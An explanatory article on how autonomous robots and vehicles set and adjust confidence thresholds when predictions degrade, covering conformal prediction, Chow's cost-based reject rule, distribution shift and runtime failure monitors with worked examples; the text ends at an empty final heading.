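# Adjusting an autonomous system's confidence thresholds when its predictions start to fail

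## How an autonomous system acts on predictions, and why unfamiliar conditions break them

An autonomous system is a machine or piece of software that takes actions with little or no human supervision. Driverless cars, delivery robots and software agents all act on predictions, such as where the next car will be in two seconds or whether a change to a file will do what the user wanted. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, divide the process into four stages. Sensors capture the surroundings, perception software turns the data into objects, planning software predicts possible futures and picks an action, and controllers carry it out. Because the planning software bases its choice on its predictions, an error in a prediction carries through to the action.

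Developers build and test an autonomous system's predictor on recorded data. As real conditions drift away from that data, the predictions often get worse. One remedy is for the system to adjust its confidence, a number attached to each prediction that estimates how likely it is to be right or how far off it may be. The system acts on a prediction at normal speed only if its confidence reaches a set level, called the confidence threshold. A system that compares its predictions with what actually happens can lower its confidence when they fail, slow down or hand over to a person, and speed up again when the predictions recover.

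### A delivery robot and its circle

A delivery robot on a city pavement might use a model that takes the last few seconds of a pedestrian's movement and predicts the point where that person will be one second from now. The prediction is rarely exact, so the robot draws a circle around the point and looks for a path that stays outside it. If it finds one at normal speed, it takes it. Otherwise it uses a fallback, such as slowing down. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) presents a planner of this kind and tests it in simulation, with a mobile robot and with a car at an intersection full of pedestrians.

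The nonconformity score measures how badly an outcome disagrees with a prediction. Here it is the distance between the predicted point and the pedestrian's actual position. The circle is a prediction set, a region meant to contain the true outcome with a stated frequency. If the pedestrian ends up outside the circle, the prediction has missed. The operator chooses the target miss rate α, the share of predictions allowed to miss. Here α is 10%, so the robot's stated confidence in each circle is 90%. The robot applies its threshold by keeping normal speed only if its path stays clear of the 90% circle.

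The 90% figure is meaningful only if the predictions are well calibrated, which means that stated confidence matches observed frequency. The circles are well calibrated if about 90 of every 100 pedestrians end up inside them. Circles five metres wide would hold nearly every pedestrian, so they would be badly calibrated because they are too cautious.

Many models output confidence scores. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) advise against taking these scores at face value, because they can be far too high when a model fits its training data too closely. They correct the scores using data the model has never seen.

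### Ninety-nine recorded errors

The standard way to make that correction is split conformal prediction. Engineers split the records, using one part to train the model and the other to measure its mistakes. For the robot, they take 99 recorded encounters not used in training, each with a different pedestrian. They run the model on each one and measure how far the prediction was from the real position. Then they sort the 99 distances from smallest to largest and pick the 90th. If that distance is 0.5 m, the robot from then on draws a circle with a radius of 0.5 m around every predicted point.

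In general, with n recorded errors, the rule uses the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest error, where the brackets mean rounding up. For n = 99 and α = 0.1, this gives 100 × 0.9 = 90, the 90th smallest. The extra 1 accounts for the new pedestrian, whose error is not yet known. It also means that the rule needs a minimum number of recorded errors. With only eight and the same α, the formula gives the ninth smallest, which does not exist, so the only safe radius is infinite.

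The circle drawn from the 99 old errors has at least a 90% chance of containing a new pedestrian, provided the new error is of the same kind as the old ones. If all hundred errors are ranked by size, the new one is equally likely to have any rank. In 90 of those ranks, it is no larger than the 90th smallest old error, so the pedestrian is inside the circle. Angelopoulos and Bates also give an upper bound on this chance, 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which is 91% here. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves the guarantee in general, without assuming that the model is good. The guarantee still holds for a poor model, but the circle is larger and the robot takes longer detours.

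The argument depends on the new error being "of the same kind" as the old ones. The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that the errors, old and new together, are equally likely to appear in any order. If the hundred errors were shuffled, a statistician could only guess which one was new. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this condition, but twenty consecutive errors on the same pedestrian followed by one on a stranger generally do not, which is why the engineers took one error per encounter.

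Even when the condition holds, the 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. Another set of 99 pedestrians would have given a slightly different radius. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of the true hit rate across such sets, which for this robot is Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about three percentage points. A robot whose circles really hold only 86% of pedestrians may just have had an unlucky calibration set. With 1,000 recorded errors, the true rate typically lies between 88% and 92%.

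The figure is also an average over different kinds of pedestrian. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. Prediction sets that always contain the outcome for A and never for B would still contain it exactly 90% of the time overall. If group B were small children, no operator would accept this failure, but operators couldn't detect it from the overall figure.

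A robot also makes many predictions on one trip, so a 10% chance of a miss on each soon adds up. Lindemann and colleagues therefore divide the permitted failure probability evenly among the time steps. In one test, they allowed a 5% chance of failure over 20 steps, or 0.25% per step. Of 500 simulated walks, 498 (99.6%) stayed inside their regions at every step, above the required 95%. But the calibration and test walks came from the same simulator with the same settings, and a real street may not match the calibration conditions.

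### When the street changes

Distribution shift is a change between the data a model was built or calibrated on and the data it now receives. Hodge and colleagues distinguish two broad forms. In the first, the inputs change but their relation to the outcomes stays the same, as when a vision model trained on daytime images runs at night. In the second, the relation itself changes, as when the tyres lose friction and the same steering command moves the vehicle differently. Invented numbers for three bad days of the delivery robot's operation show how either form affects the miss rate.

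The first is a street festival. Suppose that on ordinary days nine people in ten walk straight through and one in ten stops and turns to look at things. The circle misses 5% of the walkers and 55% of the browsers, so it misses 10% of people overall. At the festival half the crowd is browsing, so the miss rate rises to 30% even though neither group behaves differently.

On ice, people shuffle, slip and catch themselves, so the same few seconds of movement lead to a different position one second later. Suppose this makes every prediction error 50% larger. Any error that used to exceed 0.33 m now exceeds 0.5 m and counts as a miss. If 25 of the 99 recorded errors were above 0.33 m, the miss rate rises from 10% to about 25%.

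Finally, someone knocks the camera and turns it by five degrees. This shifts the apparent position of a pedestrian six metres away sideways by about half a metre, the full radius of the circle. More than half of the people at that distance now fall outside it. This fault is also harder to catch, because the robot checks its predictions against positions measured with the same crooked camera, so the shift can largely cancel out.

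The robot still reports 90% on all three days because it derives that figure from the 99 old errors and the chosen α, and neither has changed.

The same pattern appears in real data. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) computed 90% prediction sets for the daily volatility of share prices. They recalculated the sets from the latest 1,250 trading days, but the hit rate over two-year windows still strayed far from 90%, and the sets for the mortgage company Fannie Mae failed during the 2008 financial crisis. Gibbs and Candès examined twelve stocks and plotted four, which they chose because the method clearly failed on them, so the result shows that such failures happen but not how common they are.

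Most of the evidence for robots comes from simulation. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) calibrated a planner in a two-lane corridor with two other moving agents, then changed the agents' speeds and destinations. With the prediction regions left unchanged, a planner that fixed its whole route at the start frequently broke the safety rule. A planner that replanned at every step did better, even where agents fell outside their predicted regions more often than intended. Collisions happened only when an agent ended up far outside its region. A rising rate of such misses is therefore a warning of accidents but a poor estimate of their number, because most misses are harmless and quick replanning prevents some of the rest from causing harm.

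Recalibrating during operation does not fully solve the problem. The crowd-navigation system in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) updates its prediction regions as it runs, with a target miss rate of 10%. In unfamiliar scenes, its coverage can still drop below target for a while because the prediction errors have changed. The system also trims its regions to leave the robot room to move, which weakens the coverage guarantee and may explain part of the shortfall.

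The robot itself can cause the shift. Lindemann and colleagues assume that its movements do not change how people walk, but note that this assumption fails when the robot comes too close to them. People step aside for a robot or stop to watch it. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) points out that each new plan alters the distribution of human motion, so prediction regions computed in advance lose their guarantee. Slowing down for safety is also a change of plan, so it can have the same effect.

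### Strange inputs and wrong predictions

Checking for novelty, which is how unfamiliar an input is compared with past data, does not reliably catch prediction errors. A man in a full carnival costume may resemble nothing in the training images and still walk home in a straight line at a steady pace. The prediction is correct, so slowing down for him wastes time. Error without novelty is more dangerous. Black ice looks like wet pavement, which is common in the recordings, so a check on the image does not flag it even as pedestrians slide outside the circles predicted for them.

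Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested the distinction between unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions on runtime monitors, which watch a system in operation and raise an alarm when something seems to be going wrong. The monitor that looked best at spotting unfamiliar inputs was not reliably the best at catching wrong predictions, and they argue for judging monitors by how well they catch wrong predictions. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) similarly distinguishes benign shifts, under which performance holds up, from harmful ones, and recommends warnings only for harmful shifts.

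Novelty can increase without predictions getting worse, and one reason is mathematical. The usual measures of difference between two sets of data have no sign, so they grow with any change, including one that makes the predictions better. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models that predict from tables of data, makes this point and supports it with tests on income records and on hospital readmissions of diabetes patients, where the data shifted without a corresponding loss of accuracy. Novelty still has one advantage, which is that a system can measure it before the outcome is known. The outcome comes one second later for the robot and can take weeks for other systems.

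### The loop, and what each mistake costs

A robot that adjusts its confidence to its own record repeats a short cycle:

1. Predict. The robot computes the pedestrian's position one second ahead, draws the circle, and stores both.
2. Act. It drives on at normal speed if its path is clear of the circle, and uses a fallback if not.
3. Observe. One second later it measures where the pedestrian actually is.
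4. Compare. It checks whether that position lies inside the stored circle, and by how much it is off.
5. Adjust. After a miss it enlarges later circles, and after a hit it shrinks them slightly. Adaptive conformal inference, the method of Gibbs and Candès, sets the two changes so that the long-run miss rate approaches α.
6. Recover. When the ice melts the hits accumulate, the circles return to their old size, and so does the robot's speed.

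In *CoCoNav*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) built the whole cycle for robots moving through crowds and ran it in simulation and on a four-legged robot. Their system predicts twelve steps ahead and keeps a separate error bound for each step, since later steps go wrong differently from earlier ones. It also stores each forecast with the bound in force at the time. Once the outcome is known, the system compares the forecast's error with that stored bound, because the current bound may have changed since the forecast was made.

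The adjustment can err toward over-caution or over-trust. Over-caution means holding back when acting would have had the better expected outcome, which wastes time. Over-trust means acting when holding back would have had the better expected outcome, which can cause accidents. Lindemann and colleagues mention an extreme case of over-caution, the robot freezing problem, in which the uncertainty grows so large that a robot finds no acceptable path and stands still.

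Guo and colleagues measured both collisions and delays. In one simulated setting, a robot had to cross a ten-metre square against a stream of eight pedestrians, ten times with each planner. A planner that reacted only to people's current positions collided in every run. Another used adaptive conformal regions that grew far too large. It took 102 seconds on average and never reached the goal within the time limit. The researchers' own system took 39 seconds on average, succeeded in nine of ten runs and had no collisions.

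In another comparison from the same paper, Guo and colleagues kept their planner and changed only the rule for adjusting the bounds, in a crowd of eight people walking in all directions. With their own rule, the robot reached the goal every time, in 29 seconds on average, but collided in 20% of runs. With the rule that produced oversized regions, it collided in 10% of runs, took 59 seconds, and arrived in time in only 20% of runs. If each figure again comes from ten runs, the difference in collisions is a single run. The difference in time is much too large to be luck, and it came from how the robot adjusted its confidence, since it was adjusting throughout under both rules.

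## Setting the first confidence threshold from the costs of error and delay

The delivery robot's operator had no justification for choosing a target miss rate of 10%. It is better to set the first threshold by comparing the cost of acting on a wrong prediction with the cost of pausing. If an error costs fifty times as much as a pause, the robot should act on predictions with up to a one-in-fifty chance of being wrong.

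### Chow's rule

The rule comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Such a machine can reject a smudged letter and leave it for a second scan or a human inspector. In 1957, C. K. Chow worked out which letters the machine should reject. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), Chow derived how many rejections it takes to avoid an error.

Let p be the probability that a prediction is right. If acting on a right prediction costs nothing, the expected cost of acting is the chance of an error times its cost. A pause costs the same whether or not the prediction was right. The system should therefore act when

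(1 − p) × cost of error < cost of pausing,

which is the same as

p > 1 − (cost of pausing ÷ cost of error).

Suppose an error costs 50 and a pause costs 1. The system should then act when p, its probability of being right, is above 1 − 1/50 = 0.98. The expected cost of acting is 0.5 at p = 0.99, which is less than the cost of a pause, and 1.5 at p = 0.97, which is more. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so they can be in money, seconds of delay or any other unit that measures both. If an error actually costs 100 and a pause still costs 1, the threshold should be 0.99.

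For the delivery robot, an error is a pedestrian who ends up in its path. If the path stays clear of the 98% circle, the chance of an error is at most 2%, and usually lower, because a person who leaves the circle may well walk away from the robot. With 99 recorded prediction errors, the radius of this circle is the 98th smallest. The original 90% circle would make sense if a pedestrian in the path were only ten times as bad as a pause.

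*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to tests of language models. It proposes that a test should state a confidence target t, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With t = 0.98, the deduction is 49. Abstaining therefore scores 1 point less than a right answer, and a mistake scores 50 points less, the same numbers as in the example above.

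Telling a model the costs doesn't make it follow the rule, though. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models rarely abstained even when the stated penalty for mistakes was raised. Applying the optimal rule outside the model, using the confidence it had stated, improved scores significantly. This is a reason to put the threshold in separate code. However, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained for one particular penalty beat an external threshold when penalties were high.

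### How many pauses it takes to avoid an error

Acting only on sufficiently confident predictions is called selective prediction. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes it with two numbers. Coverage is the share of cases the system acts on, and risk is its average loss on those cases, here its error rate. Each threshold gives one pair of numbers, and these pairs form a risk-coverage curve that runs from full coverage to zero risk. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that in some learning problems the system can guarantee zero errors only by rejecting every case, even though a perfect classifier exists.

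How much accuracy a higher threshold gains, and how many cases it gives up, depends on the model. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) tested a model that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways. The model was right 35% of the time when it acted on every case. A threshold of 0.6 raised accuracy to 86%, but the model then acted on only 8% of cases. A threshold of 0.95 gave nearly 99% accuracy on fewer than 1% of cases, so a hospital that needed 98% accuracy would get almost no use from this model.

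A confidence threshold discards much less correct work when the model is stronger. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimated the confidence of language models and agents in their own work, then dropped the least-confident tenth of the attempts. For Gemini 3.5 Flash on AppWorld, a test of agents, accuracy rose from 80.5% on all attempts to 89.2% on those that remained. Dropping only failures would have given 89.4%, so nearly all the dropped attempts were failures.

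Chow also proved that the threshold determines how many more cases the system must pause on to avoid one more error. At a threshold of 0.98, that number is about fifty, and 49 of those predictions would have been right. Since one error is as bad as fifty pauses, raising the threshold further would do more harm than good.

Operators often set a target error rate, such as 2%, instead of a confidence threshold. The target applies to the average over all predictions, while a threshold of 0.98 applies to each one. Suppose an error costs 50 and a pause costs 1, and that out of 100 predictions, 80 have a 99.5% chance of being right and 20 have a 95% chance. If the system acts on all of them, it makes 1.4 expected errors, which meets the target at a cost of 70. If it pauses on the 20 less certain ones, it makes 0.4 expected errors, and the total cost, including the pauses, is 40.

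### When a stated 0.98 no longer means 0.98

Chow's rule requires the true probability, but the system has only the probability its model outputs. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which scores answers by an equivalent rule, notes that the rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of success.

Suppose the pavement freezes, and only 90% of the predictions with a stated confidence of 0.98 are now right. Acting on one of them has an expected cost of 0.10 × 50 = 5, against 1 for pausing. The costs of error and delay haven't changed, so the robot still needs a true probability of 0.98 to act. But its stated confidence no longer matches the true probability, and it has to correct for the difference.

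Suppose errors have become five times as frequent at every level of confidence, so that a stated confidence s corresponds to a true probability of 1 − 5(1 − s). The operator can keep the threshold at 0.98 and discount the confidence, so that 0.98 becomes 0.90 and 0.996 becomes 0.98, or leave the confidence alone and raise the threshold to 0.996. The robot acts on the same predictions either way. The two corrections are equivalent as long as the discount is the same for all cases and a higher stated confidence always means a higher true probability. Applying both would be a mistake, since the robot would then act only on predictions stated at 0.9992 or above.

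Discounting the stated confidence is more convenient than adjusting thresholds when several decisions use the same confidence. An operator who adjusts thresholds has to move each one separately. For example, an action that needs a true probability of 0.90 would now need a stated confidence of 0.98.

A discount can also vary by kind of case. If only one stretch of pavement is icy, raising a single threshold will slow the robot everywhere. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes.

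The correction only has to be accurate near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it doesn't matter whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. An operator with few recorded outcomes can therefore concentrate on predictions close to the threshold.

### What a new threshold cannot repair

A threshold also depends on ranking, meaning that predictions with higher confidence are right more often. Good calibration does not guarantee this. A model that gives every prediction a confidence of 0.90 and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help in choosing which predictions to act on.

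Distribution shift can even reverse the ranking. Suppose the robot's model is most confident about people who walk briskly in a straight line. On ice, these people slip most, and slow walkers become easy to predict. The numbers below are invented.

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Right on a dry day | Right on ice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 (brisk walkers) | 100 | 99 | 80 |
| 0.95 (average walkers) | 100 | 95 | 90 |
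| 0.90 (slow walkers) | 100 | 90 | 99 |

On a dry day, a threshold of 0.98 lets the robot act only on the brisk walkers. The total cost is 250, made up of 50 for one error and 200 for 200 pauses. On ice, the same threshold costs 1,200. Lowering it to 0.95 raises the cost to 1,600, and acting on everything costs 1,550. The best choice on ice is a threshold above 0.99, which makes the robot pause every time and costs 300. Acting on the slow walkers alone would cost 250, but no threshold can include them and exclude the other two groups.

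*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) explains why. Any correction that preserves the order of the scores accepts the same predictions at a given coverage. In the invented case, the operator could still change the order by setting each group's confidence to its new accuracy, if each group had enough outcomes. If all three groups had fallen to 90% accuracy, that wouldn't work either, and the robot would need new information, such as a measure of how slippery the ground is.

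Rabanser and Papernot also tested this on image classifiers. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a model's raw scores by a constant, improved calibration but barely brought the models closer to a perfect ordering. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks helped most, because it can reorder them. Corrupted images, or images from a different hospital, moved the models further from a perfect ordering.

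*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a similar loss in models that analyse geospatial data. The measured gap between their risk-coverage curves and perfect ordering rose from 0.038 on clean data to 0.187 under distribution shift. Many of the errors had high confidence, so withholding low-confidence predictions did not catch them. Monitors for robots can also lose their ranking.

More caution can then make the accepted predictions worse. In another of Doku's tests, a model predicted film ratings, with higher confidence when both the user and the film had many past ratings. On later ratings, dropping the least-confident 10% of predictions reduced the typical error slightly, from 1.027 to 1.021, but dropping 25% raised it slightly, to 1.035. Doku's explanation is that a long history does not show which users' tastes have changed. Confidence based on the disagreement among five models worked better.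 Dropping 25% of predictions on that basis reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001.

Doku gives a simple check for this problem. The operator sorts predictions into confidence bands and looks for a band that was right more often than all the predictions above it combined. Doku proves that if no such band exists, however the bands are drawn, raising the threshold never lowers the accuracy of the accepted predictions. The hospital model passed a check with five bands, as its accuracy rose from 23% in the lowest to 94% in the highest. The robot on ice fails the check because its predictions for slow walkers are 99% right and the rest are only 85% right. Doku recommends the check before deployment, but conditions such as ice can develop later, so it makes sense to repeat the check on recent outcomes.

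### When stopping is the dangerous choice

The cost of a pause also depends on where it happens. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes this cost as c(x), where x is the situation, and for a driverless car it can vary widely. The usual fallback is to slow down, pull over or stop. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) points out that this assumes that less motion means less risk and that other road users can adapt to a stationary vehicle. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), stopping in a motorway traffic lane is usually unsafe because of the difference in speed, while the hard shoulder usually carries the least risk. A stopped robotaxi can also block the street.

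If an error still costs 50 but stopping in a live lane costs 10, the threshold falls to 1 − 10/50 = 0.80. When the car's predictions are right 90% of the time, driving on costs 5 on average and stopping costs 10, so the car should drive on. At the same accuracy, the delivery robot should pause. If stopping cost 50 or more, it would never be the better choice, however doubtful the prediction.

A car in that position needs another option, such as driving slowly to the hard shoulder, and should compare the expected costs of all three. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) likewise argues that a vehicle must assess its surroundings before it chooses a fallback, because stopping may leave the risk unacceptably high.

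Errors differ in cost as well, so each action needs its own threshold. Suppose a pause costs the delivery robot 1 each time. Choosing the slower side of a wide pavement might cost 2, which gives a threshold of 0.5. An error while passing close to a pedestrian might cost 50, which gives 0.98. Crossing a road in the mistaken belief that an approaching car will stop might cost 5,000, which gives 0.9998. With a single threshold of 0.98, the robot would often wait needlessly on the pavement, and it would cross the road at an expected cost of up to 100 when waiting costs 1.

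The threshold for crossing is also hard to support with data. Split conformal prediction needs at least 4,999 recorded errors to produce a 99.98% prediction set, and the robot has 99. Until it has enough, it should wait for a green light or ask a person.

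## Choosing the signal that shows predictions are failing

Before the delivery robot can lower its confidence on ice, it has to detect that its predictions have got worse. The most direct signal is the observed error, which the robot can measure one second after each prediction. Three other signals can be measured without knowing the outcome: how unfamiliar the input is, how much several models disagree about it, and how consistent one model's outputs are.

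| Signal | What it measures | When it is available | What it costs | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observed error | Gap between prediction and outcome | After the outcome | Storing predictions and measuring outcomes | Anything that has not yet gone wrong |
| Novelty | Distance of the input from past data | Before acting | A detector fitted to past data | Changes that leave the input looking the same, such as black ice |
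| Ensemble disagreement | Spread among several models' predictions | Before acting | Training and running several models | Mistakes that the models share |
| Self-consistency | Agreement among one model's own outputs | At once or after several steps, depending on the method | Extra samples or stored outputs | Mistakes that the model makes consistently |

### Novelty of the input

One common novelty detector, random network distillation, uses two neural networks. Engineers give one network random weights and freeze it, then train the other to reproduce its outputs on data from successful runs. The gap between their outputs is small on inputs similar to that data and larger on unfamiliar ones, so its size serves as the novelty score. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) applies this detector to robots that learn from human demonstrations.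 The detector needs no examples of failure, which can be dangerous to collect.

Novelty detectors alone are weak predictors of failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested five on a real robot that failed in about 60% of its attempts. On familiar tasks, their balanced accuracy was between 0.54 and 0.64, where chance is 0.5. *PREFAIL* (2026) notes that such detectors tend to flag a run as a failure too early and too confidently. Novelty detectors also miss some unfamiliar objects. Hodge and colleagues point out that two objects with different meanings can have similar texture and shape, so a detector that relies on those features may not tell them apart.

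### Disagreement among models

An ensemble is a group of models that engineers usually train on the same data from different random starting points. Where the data are plentiful, the models tend to arrive at the same prediction. Where the data are sparse, they can differ. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use disagreement as their measure of novelty. Their system, UNISafe, overrides a robot's planned action if the predicted result is unsafe or too uncertain. Each model outputs a probability distribution over the next state, and the disagreement is

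D = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution),

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is.

Suppose every model gives a pedestrian an even chance of turning left or right. The average distribution is the same as each individual one, so D is zero even though the pedestrian is unpredictable. If half the models assign probability 1 to left and the other half assign it to right, D is large.

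Seo and colleagues set the alarm threshold using recorded data from familiar cases, so that D exceeds it in only a few of them. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee that D will be high in unfamiliar cases.

Disagreement among an ensemble's models can rank predictions by error well and still badly understate how large the errors are. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested a five-model ensemble that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot. Over forecasts of 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, but the true value fell within one standard deviation of the prediction only 4.6% of the time, against 68% for a well-calibrated model. The five models share a common core, and at each step the software gives all of them the same averaged prediction, which keeps them from drifting apart. When Singh let each model continue from its own predictions,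 the true value fell within one standard deviation 33% of the time. The test covered one robot with one gait, but it suggests that an operator should check the scale of an ensemble's disagreement against recorded errors before using it in a threshold.

Far from the training data, disagreement can fail even to rank predictions by their error. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) found a rank correlation between disagreement and error of 0.678 when a simulated robot took actions typical of its task, but only 0.027 when it took random actions.

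Ensemble disagreement can also fall while a long forecast is getting worse. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) started simulated robots in unfamiliar states and had a model predict 50 steps ahead without new observations. Disagreement started high but soon fell to its usual level, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. Berger and colleagues attribute this to the model's predictions drifting back towards situations that were common in training, where the ensemble agrees.

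### Agreement of one model with itself

A system with only one model can compare that model's outputs with each other. Römer and colleagues draw a batch of possible action sequences at each step and measure their entropy. They avoid variance because good plans can differ widely, for example when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side.

Another method compares successive plans where they overlap in time. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), uses this comparison to catch erratic behaviour. A robot can also fail while behaving steadily, so Sentinel has a separate model that checks whether the task is progressing.

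Comparing successive plans takes time to become useful. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tested a robot model that follows written instructions. At the first step there was no earlier plan to compare, and the comparison became one of the best signals only after about twelve steps. Rewording the instruction and comparing the resulting actions gave a weak signal at the first step, scoring a failing run higher than a successful one about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

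In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) check safety estimates for self-consistency. Their system, ACoFi, uses a learned safety value that estimates how close a robot will come to failure even if it takes the safest available actions from now on. ACoFi computes this value before an action and again after the next observation. If the new estimate is often lower than the old one, ACoFi requires a larger safety margin.

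In a simulated car with randomly varying steering, ACoFi had 1.7 unsafe steps per run of about 600 steps, compared with 4.8 for a fixed margin. However, Huriot and colleagues counted a step as unsafe when the learned value that ACoFi uses was too low, so their test could not reveal errors in that value.

### A car that moves faster than predicted

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, compared these signals with observed error. Their world model was a neural network that compressed camera images into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicted how an action would change it. They trained it on 1,500 simulated drives over a normal surface, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. At each step, they measured the distance between the predicted latent state and the one computed from the new image.

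This distance rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and their system steered away from the obstacle in time. With UNISafe, ensemble disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the car collided. With ACoFi, the self-consistency score remained at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, and the car also collided.

UNISafe and ACoFi both relied on models trained without data from the slippery zone. The members of UNISafe's ensemble made similar predictions, and ACoFi's safety estimates were consistent with the same wrong model. When Cao and Bansal mapped the ensemble's disagreement across the area, they found no noticeable difference between the slippery zone and the rest.

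They designed this case to isolate one weakness, so it shows that the two signals can fail, but not how often. The kind of change may also matter. In the tests by Huriot and colleagues, speed and steering varied randomly around their usual values, which can make successive safety estimates conflict. In the slippery zone, the speed was always too high, so the model could be wrong in the same way at every step.

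### Assuming the worst nearby state

Cao and Bansal use the observed error to decide when a backup controller should take over. An ordinary safety filter computes the safety value of the next predicted state and hands over if it is below a threshold. Their filter allows for the prediction being wrong:

1. It measures the latest prediction error and adds it to a record of past errors.
2. It sets a radius from that record, using adaptive conformal inference to aim for a chosen share of errors within it.
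3. It searches all the states within that radius of the predicted one for the lowest safety value.
4. It hands over if this lowest value is below the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and the predicted state has a safety value of 0.40. After several small errors, the radius is small and the worst state within it might have a value of 0.30, so the robot continues. After several large errors, the radius is larger and might include a state with a value of 0.05. The backup controller then takes over, although the prediction has not changed.

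The filter caps the radius because an unlimited one could make the search include physically impossible states, and the robot would keep stopping because of them. For a simulated robot arm, Cao and Bansal calculated the 90th-percentile error in each of 100 recorded runs, then set the cap at roughly the 95th percentile of those 100 figures, which was 2.0. The radius starts at the cap, so the filter is most cautious at the beginning, when it has no recent errors to use. The cap also limits the protection, because an error larger than 2.0 puts the true state outside the region the filter searches.

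Cao and Bansal prove an upper bound on how often errors exceed the radius, but it is loose on short runs. With the simulated arm's settings, the bound is a fraction 0.3 + 17/T of the steps, where T is the number of steps in the run. For a run of 100 steps, this is 47%. The bound holds with at least 95% probability if the new run is of the same kind as the recorded ones. The filter can break this condition, since its recovery movements may not appear in the recordings.

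### Results with a robot arm

The simulated arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under ordinary conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the other methods'. The researchers then changed the world model's time step in some runs and delayed its observations in others. With these changes, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often left the task unfinished. It repeatedly classified states as unfamiliar and therefore unsafe, so the backup controller kept taking over and the arm stalled.

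Their own filter had the highest success rate under shift and far fewer failures than ACoFi or a filter that did not adapt, but it left more runs unfinished than under ordinary conditions. They argue that this matters less than failure because a toppled vase is irreversible, unlike an unfinished run. But the same argument also supports using UNISafe. If a failure is fifty times as bad as an unfinished run, a filter that stalls often could still do less harm overall.

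Cao and Bansal also tested a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed recorded movements, 20 that had originally failed and 20 that had succeeded, in each of three conditions with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. They counted a failed movement as rescued if the filter intervened in time to keep the tomato from landing outside the bin.

Under ordinary conditions, all four filters rescued many movements. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, UNISafe and Cao and Bansal's filter still rescued many, while the other two mostly failed. In the third condition, the world model received observations that were ten steps (about two-thirds of a second) old. The best of the other filters then rescued 50% fewer movements than Cao and Bansal's. Old images still look normal, which may be why the ensemble's predictions continued to agree.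 But the images no longer matched the arm's current actions, so the prediction error was high.

With only 20 failed movements per condition, the exact size of that advantage is uncertain. UNISafe had also stalled in simulation, but the replays gave it no opportunity to do so. The search for the worst state more than doubled the computing time, from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, which is still less than the roughly 67 milliseconds available at the arm's 15 steps per second.

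### When the first error is too late

Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method gives no formal guarantee of safety and adapts only after errors appear. In some tasks, the first error is a disaster. Seo and colleagues use Jenga, in which players pull blocks out of a tower, and their training data contain few of the ways the tower can fall. A robot that relied on observed error might discover that its model was wrong only when the tower collapsed, whereas a robot with a novelty signal can reject an unfamiliar move before making it. The jerked tomato example supports this argument, since UNISafe flagged the sudden movement as unfamiliar and intervened.

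Novelty detection can also give a warning before the system reaches an unfamiliar state. Hodge and colleagues describe a system for autonomous ships in which a simulated copy of the vessel predicts its next state and a second network checks whether that state is unfamiliar. They also give a reason to be cautious in unfamiliar conditions even while the predictions remain accurate. Engineers' argument that a system is safe covers only the conditions in which they intend it to operate.

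### Combining the signals

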